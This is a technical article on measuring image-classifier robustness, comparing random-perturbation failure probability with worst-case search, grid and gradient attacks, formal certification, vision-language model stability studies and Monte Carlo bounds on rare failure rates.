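# Failure probability under random natural perturbations compared with worst-case search

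## Average-case and worst-case robustness: definitions

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Its robustness is how reliably it stays correct when the picture changes in ways that leave the subject the same. Researchers measure robustness either by estimating how often a random change causes a wrong answer or by searching the same range of changes for any one that does, however unlikely.

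When a car's camera photographs a speed-limit sign, the sign is rarely in the middle of the frame, so it may appear a few pixels to the left or right of where it was in the classifier's training images. Bumpy roads also shake the camera, which *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) gives as an everyday cause of rotated and blurred photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) traces other defects to their physical sources: Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly. A human driver reads the sign as "50" in all of these versions, but a classifier may read it as "80" in some of them.

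Such errors matter for a system's safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. A self-driving car acts on the output of its perception software, so a safety case for the car needs evidence about when and how often that software is wrong. *The missing link* (2021) offers a template for connecting the argument about the car to the evidence about its perception software.

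### The basic quantities

Here $x$ is the original photograph and $c$ is its correct class. The *perturbation set* $\Delta$ contains all the changes being tested, such as all rotations up to 30 degrees with shifts up to 3 pixels. Each member $\delta$ turns $x$ into a perturbed version $x_\delta$. The choice of $\Delta$ assumes that none of these changes alters the correct class. This holds for a speed limit sign tilted 30 degrees, but not for a "straight ahead" arrow rotated 90 degrees to the left, which a classifier would be right to label "turn left".

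For each class $i$ the classifier outputs a number $z_i$, and its answer is the class with the largest. The *score* is the best wrong class's output minus the right class's output:

$$s(x_\delta) = \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x_\delta) - z_c(x_\delta).$$

If the outputs are 7.1 for "50", 4.3 for "80" and lower for every other class, the score is −2.8 and the answer is right. The classifier fails when the score is zero or more, so a tie counts as a failure. The *failure set* $F(x)$ contains every perturbed version of $x$ that the classifier gets wrong.

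*Worst-case robustness* means that $F(x)$ is empty, i.e. the highest score anywhere in the perturbation set is below zero. This condition depends only on the image, the classifier and the perturbation set.

The average case takes one more ingredient, a *perturbation distribution*, which gives each member of the set its probability. With $q(\delta)$ as its density, the *local failure probability* is

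$$p(x) = \int_{\Delta} \mathbf{1}[s(x_\delta) \ge 0]\, q(\delta)\, d\delta.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one for a failure and zero otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the failure set. *Average-case robustness* is $1 - p(x)$. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) puts the problem in this form and calls $q$ the input model. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark for average-case robustness, interprets $p(x)$ as the long-run fraction of independent random perturbations that produce an error.

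Papers define $c$ differently. Webb and colleagues use the classifier's own answer on the unperturbed image, so a failure is a change of answer. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, use the true label when they assess a whole network, because a network that always gave the same wrong answer would otherwise pass. The two criteria agree whenever the classifier gets the original image right. The true label is the better choice for a safety question, so $c$ means the true label from here on.

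### A small example

Suppose the perturbation set contains only rotations from −30 to +30 degrees, and three invented classifiers all read the unrotated sign correctly. The table gives $p(x)$ under a uniform distribution of angles and under a normal distribution centered at zero with a standard deviation of 5 degrees.

| Classifier | Angles at which it fails | Worst-case test | $p(x)$, uniform | $p(x)$, normal |
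|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.000° to 17.006° | fails | 0.0001 | 0.0000015 |
| B | beyond 15° in either direction | fails | 0.5 | 0.0027 |
| C | none | passes | 0 | 0 |

When rotations are drawn uniformly, classifier A errs on one in ten thousand, but it still fails the worst-case test, as B does. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, make the same point with two images. The model classifies 99% of the neighbourhood correctly around one image and 1% around the other, but a worst-case test treats both as equally non-robust.

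The last two columns show that changing the distribution cuts B's failure probability by a factor of about 185 but leaves the worst-case results unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that in practice the tester rarely knows the distribution, and that the usual Gaussian and uniform choices are only illustrations. The distribution may also vary from image to image, since noise can increase in dark regions and motion blur can depend on an object's speed. Wang and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, accept that an accurate model is typically out of reach and recommend choosing a distribution that reflects the kinds of change one wants robustness to. That seems reasonable for training a network but less so for supporting a safety claim, because $p(x)$ applies to the road only to the extent that $q$ describes conditions there.

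The two quantities agree when the failure set is empty, because $p(x)$ is then zero under every distribution. Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that average-case robustness, averaged over images, is never lower than worst-case robustness. Worst-case robustness equals average-case robustness under the least favourable distribution if an opponent may pick any distribution, including one that puts all its weight on a single perturbation.

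Conversely, $p(x) = 0$ does not strictly imply that the failure set is empty. If a classifier fails only at exactly 17 degrees, $p(x)$ is zero under a continuous distribution, because any single angle has probability zero, but the classifier still fails the worst-case test. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases with the essential supremum, a maximum that ignores sets of probability zero, and notes that it is a weaker adversary than the true maximum. This exception is mostly a technicality. Where the score varies continuously, any failure with a score strictly above zero is surrounded by other failures, which have positive probability if the distribution covers the region. A much larger problem in practice is that this probability may be far too small to notice.

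### Four questions

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, sorts robustness tests by the question they answer:

- Does the perturbation set contain any failure?
- How large can the set grow before it contains one?
- Which member of the set produces the highest loss? (Loss is a measure of how wrong the output is; the score can stand in for it here.)
- How probable is a failure when the perturbation is random?

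Only the question about probability involves a distribution. Zhao groups the other three questions under worst-case robustness, but they need different tools. Logic solvers can determine whether a failure exists, reachability analysis (which bounds a network's possible outputs) can find a safe radius, and gradient-based attacks search for the highest loss.

The two measures can rank classifiers differently. The largest safe angles for A and B are close, at 17 and 15 degrees, but their values of $p(x)$ under the uniform distribution differ by a factor of 5,000. Both rankings are valid, and a buyer of the system would want to know both figures.

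ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) makes a similar division. It separates formal methods, which check whether a property is provable over the whole domain of use, from statistical methods, which check whether a measured figure reaches a target. It also includes empirical methods, such as field trials, which rely partly on expert judgement.

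### One image and many images

Both $p(x)$ and the worst-case verdict describe a single photograph, so researchers call them *local*. A *global* quantity averages a local one over many photographs, ideally drawn from the operational profile, which is the distribution of the system's inputs and operating conditions in actual use. The average of $p(x)$ is the error rate on randomly perturbed images.

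Averaging the worst-case verdict over images gives the share of images whose failure set is empty, which most papers call adversarial accuracy. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls measures of this type "averaged worst-case" robustness. The term is accurate because each image either passes or fails in the worst case, and an adversarial accuracy of 60% is the frequency of passes. A fully worst-case criterion would require an empty failure set for every possible image, which hardly any real classifier could meet.

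Wang and colleagues (2019) show how the two averages can disagree. In their example, one network for diagnosing disease from scans is worst-case robust on 80% of test images, but random noise often misleads it on the remaining 20%. Another withstands 95% of random perturbations, though it is worst-case robust on far fewer images. If noise misleads the first network half the time on its vulnerable images, it gets 10% of noisy scans wrong, compared with 5% for the second. A hospital worried only about imperfect equipment should therefore prefer the second network, though someone who expects deliberate tampering might well prefer the first.

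Averaging $p(x)$ over images also obscures how robust the most robust images are. Suppose $p(x)$ is one in a million for 990 of a thousand photographs and 0.3 for the other ten. The average is about 0.003, nearly all of it from those ten, and it would barely change if $p(x)$ were a thousand times smaller for the 990.

Worst-case robustness also depends on whether the perturbation is chosen before or after the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy over the whole distribution of images that any small perturbation can produce. Taken literally, this definition requires the opponent to use the same perturbation on every image, which is an easier test for the classifier than the usual one, where the opponent picks a new perturbation for each image. For random perturbations from a fixed distribution, averaging over images first or perturbations first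 gives the same result.

### Rival names

Most papers use "adversarial robustness" for the worst case, even when there is no attacker, and some use "deterministic robustness". The average case has more names. Webb and colleagues use "statistical robustness", and Hendrycks and Dietterich use "corruption robustness" for a global average over corruption types such as noise, blur and fog. "Probabilistic robustness" is the common term in recent work, for instance in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026). *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the failure probability itself "probabilistic vulnerability".

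Robey and colleagues use "probabilistic robustness" to mean something substantively different. They count an image as robust if its failure probability is within a fixed tolerance, say 1%. This is again a pass-or-fail verdict, but with a threshold above zero. At 1%, both A and B would pass under the normal distribution in the table, but B would fail under the uniform one.

### Three parameters or three thousand

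Shifts, rotations and blur take fewer values to specify than pixel noise. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) describe each perturbation by a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle. They allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on a 32 × 32 image and 24 pixels on a 299 × 299 image. A grid with five values for each shift and 31 for the angle has 775 points, few enough for a computer to try them all. Blur of a given type adds one more parameter, its width. In *PRoA*, Zhang and colleagues use the term *functional perturbations* for changes that a parameterised function applies to the image. A grid search can still miss failures between the grid's points. The 31 angles are 2 degrees apart, and classifier A's failures, just above 17 degrees, lie between two of them.

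Pixel noise changes every value in the image separately. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a grid with only two settings for each would have $2^{3072}$ points, a number with 925 digits. Even at a fixed noise level, the sensor produces thousands of separate errors. Researchers usually bound such noise by a *norm ball*, the set of all changes whose size, by some measure of distance, stays within a fixed radius. Norm balls suit geometric changes badly because, as Engstrom and colleagues observe, a slightly shifted or rotated image can look almost the same to a person and yet differ greatly from the original when compared pixel by pixel.

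Han and colleagues note that Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ values concentrates near a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ as $d$ grows. For 3,072 values, almost all draws have a length close to $55\sigma$. A thousand uniform draws of a shift and an angle spread over the whole perturbation set, whereas a thousand draws of pixel noise land in a thin shell and leave nearly every direction within it untested.

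## Searching for the worst perturbation, and how far it falls below random testing

A tester looking for a shift or rotation that makes the network fail can try nearly all of them. For pixel noise, the only practical search follows the gradient of the network's output. The gradient is a poor guide for finding failing rotations.

### Three searches over shifts and rotations

Engstrom and colleagues tried three searches over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size.

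*Gradient search* adjusts the shift and angle step by step to increase the classifier's loss. The program starts with a random angle and random horizontal and vertical shifts, transforms the image and runs the classifier on it. The pixels of a rotated image rarely line up with those of the original, so the program computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones (bilinear interpolation). The averaging weights vary continuously with the angle and shifts, so the program can calculate the slope of the loss in each of the three parameters. It moves all three a small step uphill, returns any that has left its permitted range to the edge of that range, and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range. The method needs the network's weights because it finds the slope by differentiating through the network. If the search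 ends on a correct answer, it shows only that one route from one starting point led to no failure.

*Grid search* tries every combination in a fixed list, here the 775 described earlier. It needs only the classifier's outputs. Even when it finds no errors, the classifier may still be wrong between the grid points.

*Worst-of-k* draws $k$ perturbations at random and counts the image as failed if any of them fools the classifier. With $k = 1$ this is an ordinary random test, and as $k$ grows it approaches an exhaustive one. An image that passes probably has a small $p(x)$, though not necessarily zero. An image that fails on 7% of random perturbations still passes ten draws about half the time, since $0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$.

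### The 2017 results

Engstrom and colleagues first posted their results in 2017, and the results are best treated as historical. The networks were typical of the time: a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits), a ResNet for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes) and a larger ResNet for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). The table gives the percentage accuracy of the standard version of each network.

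| Images | Unperturbed | One random draw | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| ImageNet | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |

The CIFAR-10 network classifies 61% of images correctly after a random shift and rotation. It is correct at every point of the grid for only 3% of images.

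Gradient search did worse than ten random guesses on all three sets of images. On CIFAR-10 it even found slightly fewer failures than a single random draw, perhaps because a step of fixed size can jump over a narrow peak in the loss and land lower down. To see why gradient search failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against shift and angle. The plots show many hills, most of them low, and the search stops at the top of the nearest one. MNIST has fewer hills but large flat areas, where there is no slope to follow. The failing angles of a single image also tend to lie in several bands, with correct answers in between.

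Earlier work on pixel noise found, by contrast, that searches from different starting points end at about the same loss. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that poor local maxima are such an obstacle in the spatial problem because it has so few dimensions. A common intuition is that with thousands of parameters, some direction nearly always still increases the loss, while with three there may be none.

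Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found the same weakness in networks they had trained to resist rotations and shifts. One CIFAR-10 network had 88.84% accuracy under gradient search but 64.26% under grid search, so relying on gradient search alone would have overstated its worst-case accuracy by more than 24 percentage points.

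Lost image content explains at most a small part of the gap between random and worst-case accuracy. A rotation leaves black corners and a shift pushes part of the picture out of the frame, so some images may have lost the part that identified them. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to the CIFAR-10 images so that nothing fell outside the frame, and trained a network on the bordered images. Its accuracy was 70.23% on random perturbations and 6.55% under grid search. When they filled the empty corners with a mirror image of the picture, the standard network scored 66.42% and 5.37%.

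### Failures between the grid points

A grid search can miss failures, but every failure it finds is real, so grid accuracy is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured how loose the limit is by testing three CIFAR-10 networks on a finer grid of 7,500 points, with ten values for each shift and 75 for the angle. Compared with the coarser grid, accuracy fell from 68.14% to 65.69%, from 70.35% to 68.28% and from 75.89% to 74.58%. The coarser grid had therefore missed failures in between one and three images in every hundred. That seems tolerable for comparing networks, but not for a safety claim about a particular image.

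The error can be worse when the network's design happens to match the search grid. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested ImageNet classifiers under cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. One network used a sampling method that makes its output exactly independent of whole-pixel shifts. Its accuracy was 81.3% on unshifted images and also 81.3% under the worst of 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, so the search found no failures caused by shifting. Real camera movement isn't limited to whole pixels, however, and a second grid of 169 shifts, in half-pixel steps of up to three pixels in each direction, lowered the worst-case accuracy to 78.2%.

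### What worst-of-k reveals about the spread of failures

The random and worst-of-$k$ tests measure the same $p(x)$ in different ways. A single random draw leaves image $x_i$ correctly classified with probability $1 - p(x_i)$, so the expected accuracy over $N$ images is

$$A_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr).$$

An image passes worst-of-$k$ only if all $k$ draws leave it correct. For independent draws the probabilities multiply, which gives

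$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)^k.$$

The grid result is the share of images with no failing grid point:

$$A_{\text{grid}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{no grid point of } x_i \text{ fails}].$$

If the random draws come from the grid points, $A_k$ falls towards $A_{\text{grid}}$ as $k$ grows, because $(1-p)^k$ shrinks to zero for every image that fails at any grid point and stays at one for the rest. If the draws come from the whole continuous set, $A_k$ can eventually fall a little below $A_{\text{grid}}$, because some draws land on failures between the grid points.

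Now suppose that every CIFAR-10 image had the same failure probability. It would have to be 0.3907 to give the measured random accuracy of 60.93%, and worst-of-10 accuracy would be

$$0.6093^{10} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7%. The measured figure is 20.13%, almost thirty times as high, so the images cannot all be equally fragile. Some fail on most draws and others on few or none.

When random accuracy is 60.93%, the lowest possible worst-of-10 accuracy is 0.7%, because $(1-p)^{10}$ is convex and any spread in $p$ around its mean raises the average (Jensen's inequality). The highest possible value is 60.93% itself, which would occur if each image failed either always or never, since nine extra draws would then reveal no new failures.

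Most of the CIFAR-10 images that survive ten random draws still fail somewhere on the grid, on perturbations too rare for ten draws to hit reliably. About 20% of images survive ten draws, but only 2.80% had no failing grid point. The two random-testing measurements can't establish this without the grid search, because they also fit a mixture in which 20% of images never fail and the other 80% fail on 49% of draws. That mixture would give a random accuracy of about 61% and a worst-of-10 accuracy of about 20%, nearly all of it from the images that never fail.

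The other two networks' failures are also concentrated in some images. If every image were equally likely to fail, worst-of-10 accuracy would be 55.2% on MNIST and 1.0% on ImageNet, but Engstrom and colleagues measured 73.32% and 47.83%. Part of the ImageNet gap arises because the network misclassifies 24% of the unperturbed photographs, many of which presumably stay misclassified at nearly every angle. On MNIST, the network misclassifies less than 1% of the unperturbed images, but about 10% of the digits it classifies correctly when upright fail on a fifth or more of the grid.

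The formula for $A_k$ requires independent draws. Ten consecutive frames of the same sign, photographed by a car, are not a worst-of-10 test because the tilt and blur hardly change between frames. If the perturbations are identical, ten frames provide no more information than one.

### When the two tests disagree about which model is better

Engstrom and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone *adversarial training*, meaning it was trained on images with the most harmful pixel noise a gradient search could find. The training did not include harmful rotations. The two networks had the following accuracies, in per cent.

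| Network | Unperturbed | One random draw | Worst-of-10 | Grid of 775 | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 20.13 | 2.80 | 62.69 |
| Adversarially trained | 80.21 | 58.33 | 19.38 | 6.02 | 33.24 |

The adversarially trained network scores 2.6 points lower than the standard network on a random perturbation but 3.2 points higher on the grid, where its score is more than double the standard network's. It therefore has a higher average $p(x)$ but also more images with no failing grid point. The standard network still leads slightly after ten random draws, so the order changes somewhere between ten draws and the full grid.

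The reversal is real but fragile, because it appears only when the search combines shifts and rotations. When Engstrom and colleagues searched over shifts alone, the standard network was more accurate on the grid too, at 66.17% against 59.02%, and with rotations alone it led by 24.71% to 20.98%. In the combined search, the two networks' grid accuracies are only 3% and 6%, so neither looks fit for use.

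Gradient search would badly mislead a buyer here, because it puts the adversarially trained network 29 points behind, while the grid puts it ahead. A likely reason is that adversarial training smooths the loss, which makes it easier to climb and so makes the search stronger against that network. Results from a weak search depend on how hard the search is as well as on how robust the classifier is.

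### Blur and pixel noise

Blur of one type is the easiest perturbation to search. The program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and a single number, the width, sets the weights. Trying every width from 0 to 5 pixels in steps of 0.1 takes 51 runs of the classifier. Motion blur has a length and a direction, so it needs a two-dimensional grid. Testing only the strongest blur isn't enough, because a classifier could fail at a medium width and recover at a larger one. Engstrom and colleagues' plots show a similar pattern for rotation, with separate bands of failing angles.

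Each new parameter multiplies the number of versions to test. Adding the 51 blur widths to the 775 shifts and rotations gives 39,525 versions of every image, which is feasible for a few hundred images but slow for ten thousand. A grid is infeasible for pixel noise, so the program uses gradient search instead. At each step it computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the permitted size.

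This works because small changes add up when they all push the score the same way. To a first approximation, the score changes by the sum, over all pixel values, of the slope times the change in that value. Suppose there are 3,072 values with equal slopes and a noise limit of $\varepsilon$. A coordinated change moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, while the effects of independent noise, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, mostly cancel out. The coordinated change moves the score $\sqrt{3 \times 3072} = 96$ times as far as one standard deviation of the score change from random noise. Real networks are not linear and their slopes are not equal, but the order of magnitude explains why random noise is such a weak way to search.

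In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues added uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the inputs of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. Images that the network classified correctly without noise stayed correct with an average probability of 97.64%, and 89.82% of them had a failure probability of at most 1%. A 20-step gradient search reduced accuracy to 0.0%, so nearly every image had some noise pattern that made the network fail. With random noise four times as strong, the network was still right 47.07% of the time. These random-noise figures exclude the 5% of images that the network gets wrong without noise. Counting those as failures lowers 97.64% to about 92.6%, still far above the 0.0% under gradient search.

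When gradient search finds no harmful noise, that is stronger evidence that none exists than the same result would be for rotations, but it is not proof. On another PRBench network, a 20-step search found no harmful noise for 33.45% of images. A different attack, which used the same number of steps but maximized a different objective, found harmful noise for every image. Researchers therefore run several attacks and report the lowest accuracy, which is still only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

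### Certification

None of these searches can prove that a failure set is empty. *Formal certification* tries to prove this by reasoning about the whole perturbation set at once. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) does so for movements of a camera that looks at a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway. Rolling the camera about its line of sight rotates the picture, so ordinary image rotation is included. For a single image and a range of angles, say 0 to 5 degrees, the method works as follows.

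1. For each pixel, write its brightness as a function of the angle. The program traces the pixel back to its position in the original image and interpolates between the neighbours there. As the angle increases, the value follows a curve.
2. Sample the curve at several angles and fit straight lines just below and just above the samples. Between samples the curve may still cross these lines, so they are not yet reliable limits.
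3. Work out the fastest rate at which the gap between curve and line can change (a *Lipschitz constant*). Given the gap at two neighbouring angles and its greatest possible slope, the program can calculate how far the curve could stray across the line between them. It splits the range into shorter pieces until this estimate is close enough, then moves each line outwards by the largest possible violation. The curve now provably lies between the lines.
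4. Pass the limits for all pixels to a *verifier*, a program that decides whether any image within them would make the network answer wrongly. Durand and colleagues use one called VENUS, which turns the question into a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the system has no solution, no angle in the range causes a failure.

A method is *sound* if it certifies only images whose failure set is empty. It is *complete* if it certifies every such image, given enough time. Neither property is worth much alone, since a program that certified nothing would be sound and one that certified everything would be complete. Grid search, used as a certifier, is complete but unsound because it certifies every robust image but also some whose failures lie between the grid points.

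VENUS is complete for the problem it solves, but that problem is broader than the original one because the limits treat the pixels separately and so allow combinations of pixel values that no single rotation could produce. If VENUS finds such an image that the classifier gets wrong, the method gives no certificate, even though every real rotation may be harmless. The whole procedure is therefore sound but incomplete. A certificate rules out every failure in the range, provided that the geometry and interpolation match the real camera. Proving that a failure exists requires finding an actual angle at which the classifier fails, since a missing certificate is not enough.

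The certified shares are lower limits on worst-case accuracy. For rolls between 0 and 5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 61% of digits, 69% of CIFAR-10 images and no traffic signs. They also tested yaw, where the camera turns to one side. The certified share of digits fell from 76% for a yaw range of 1 degree to 25% for 5 degrees and zero for 10. For a classifier that pilots use to check whether the runway is visible, they certified 16% of images under camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% under rotations of 1 degree.

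The zero for traffic signs may not be entirely due to brittle networks, because 178 runs reached the time limit without an answer and loose pixel limits may account for others. Durand and colleagues take the zero as further evidence of brittleness, and earlier results on pixel noise support them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports certificates for 76 of 100 images under a mild shear (a slanting distortion) and for only 4 when the permitted shear doubles. Its verifier also had a time limit, 20 minutes per image, so some of the 72 images that lost their certificate may still be robust.

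All these ranges are far smaller than the 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues searched. The camera-motion benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses even smaller ones, with movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a camera moves on any vehicle.

A tester can cover a wide range by cutting it into small pieces and certifying each one, which also covers the values between grid points, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Rotations between −30 and +30 degrees in one-degree slices, combined with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 3 pixels in either direction in half-pixel slices, make $60 \times 12 \times 12 = 8{,}640$ pieces per image, and each piece is a separate verification problem.

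Blur is also difficult to verify because the formula for a lens's blur may contain operations that verifiers cannot handle. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, therefore trains a small neural network to approximate the manufacturer's blur formula from four parameters. The verifier then treats this small network, the step that inserts the blurred target into a background, and the detector as one long network. The resulting certificate covers the approximated blur, not the real one. *veriFIRE* argues that the difference is negligible compared with the sensor's own noise, which is plausible, but this argument relies on measurement and is not part of the proof.

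### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer image classifiers still lose accuracy in the worst case, but it is hard to say how much has changed because the tests use different perturbation sets. Michaeli and Soudry report that XCiT-Small, a transformer-based ImageNet classifier, is right on 82.0% of unshifted images. A random whole-pixel shift leaves its answer unchanged 91.4% of the time, and its accuracy is 70.9% under the worst of the 169 whole-pixel shifts. For the smaller XCiT-Nano, the three figures are 70.4%, 83.7% and 50.9%. These losses are much smaller than those of 2017, but the test is also much milder, with no rotations and shifts of at most six pixels in each direction on an image 224 pixels wide. The gap is avoidable at least for small shifts, since a version of XCiT-Small that Michaeli and Soudry redesigned to treat shifted images alike had 81.3% accuracy in the worst case,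 compared with 81.8% without shifts.

The closest recent counterparts to Engstrom and colleagues' comparison come from vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. When a question allows only a few fixed answers, the model is effectively a classifier. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, gave several models 27 altered versions of each image. They recorded how many versions changed the answer and how many images had at least one such version. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, measured the same two things on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. The table shows the results for cyclic shifts.

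| Model | Study | Shifted versions with a changed answer | Images with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani and colleagues | 6.2% | 16.8% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues used eight horizontal shifts, from 16 pixels left to 16 pixels right in steps of four. If each shift had an independent 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer on every image, about 49% of images would change at least once ($1 - 0.92^8$). The measured figure was 19%, so the changes cluster on certain images, as the failures did in 2017. Eight shifts make a very coarse grid, and a finer one would probably find more images whose answers change.

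The more dramatic totals over all 27 versions deserve less attention because the set includes text printed across the picture, such as an instruction to answer "Yes". Such text is closer to an attack than to anything a camera does by accident. For GPT-4o, 14% of versions changed the answer and 93% of images had at least one change, but the printed text alone affected 92% of images.

Both studies also count changes of answer, whereas Webb and colleagues count errors. The two counts differ greatly in Wani and colleagues' test, where shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. Accuracy hardly moved, even though one answer in sixteen changed.

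The available figures for blur come from a test that is in effect worst-of-15. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried up to 15 random variations of each image to find one that changed the model's answer. Motion blur changed the answer on 16.8% of robot scenes for Qwen3-VL-8B and 33.0% for Gemma-3-12B, both of which have public weights. Defocus blur changed it on 44.3% and 38.5% of medical images respectively, and rotations of 1.5 to 4 degrees did so on 57.3% and 63.0%.

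Jung and colleagues tested two commercial models only on slight changes of exposure, with 15 draws per image. The answer changed at least once on 9.6% of science questions for GPT-5.5 and on 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of these changes may be unrelated to exposure, since a commercial model can give different answers to the same request. The researchers ruled this out for the models with public weights by fixing every source of randomness.

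They do not give the rate for a single random draw, but the formula for $A_k$ bounds it. If all images were equally fragile, GPT-5.5's 9.6% would imply a single-draw rate of $1 - 0.904^{1/15}$, or about 0.7%. If each image either always changed or never did, the rate would be the full 9.6%. The actual rate lies between these limits, which for Claude Opus 4.8 are 1.6% and 21.7%. Such wide ranges are of little use to anyone who needs a failure rate, and 15 draws per image would have been enough to report one.

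No comparable pairs of figures seem to exist for rain, fog or neighbouring video frames. Neighbouring frames would be especially informative because the camera produces the perturbations, so the tester does not have to invent a distribution for them.

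## Estimating failure probability by plain random sampling

Fifteen random draws per image leave the failure rate very uncertain, and the obvious remedy is to draw more. *Plain Monte Carlo* draws $N$ independent perturbations from the perturbation distribution, runs the classifier on each perturbed image and counts the failures, $K$. The estimate of $p(x)$ is

$$\hat p = \frac{K}{N}.$$

The method needs only the classifier's answers and assumes nothing about the network.

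### The cost of an estimate

A single draw fails with probability $p$, so its variance is $p(1-p)$ and the standard deviation of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

This formula does not depend on the number of perturbation parameters, so a thousand draws of noise on 3,072 pixel values estimate a given $p$ as precisely as a thousand draws of a shift and an angle.

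The cost depends on how rare failures are. A relative error of 10% takes 900 draws when $p = 0.1$, but for $p = 10^{-6}$ it takes

$$N = \frac{1-p}{p \times 0.1^2} \approx 10^8.$$

Those hundred million draws contain about 100 failures, and the number of failures determines the precision. The 10% is one standard error, so the estimate is still off by more than that about a third of the time. Reducing that to one time in twenty takes nearly four times as many draws. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, report about 0.003 seconds per draw for large ImageNet networks. At that speed, $10^8$ draws take three and a half days for one image.

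### Bounds when few or no draws fail

It is cheaper to show that $p(x)$ lies below a limit than to measure it. The standard error is no help when no draw fails, because it then comes out as zero. Testers use the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson instead. With $K$ failures in $N$ draws, the upper bound $p_U$ at confidence $1-\alpha$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K}\binom{N}{j}\,p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{N-j} = \alpha.$$

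If the true probability were above $p_U$, the chance of seeing $K$ or fewer failures would be below $\alpha$. Software computes $p_U$ from the inverse of the beta distribution, as *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does for a lower bound on the probability of a classifier's most frequent answer.

With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-p_U)^N = \alpha$, so $p_U$ is approximately $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$, or $3/N$ at 95% confidence. Showing that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ therefore takes about 3 million draws without a failure, or two and a half hours at Baluta and colleagues' speed. If one draw fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/N$, so showing the same thing takes about 4.7 million draws in total. The tester has to fix $N$ in advance, because drawing until the bound looks good enough gives more chances of a lucky result than the 95% confidence level allows for.

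A classifier that meets the limit can easily fail this test. With $p = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million draws without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, $p$ has to be about $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is about 28 times lower than the limit.

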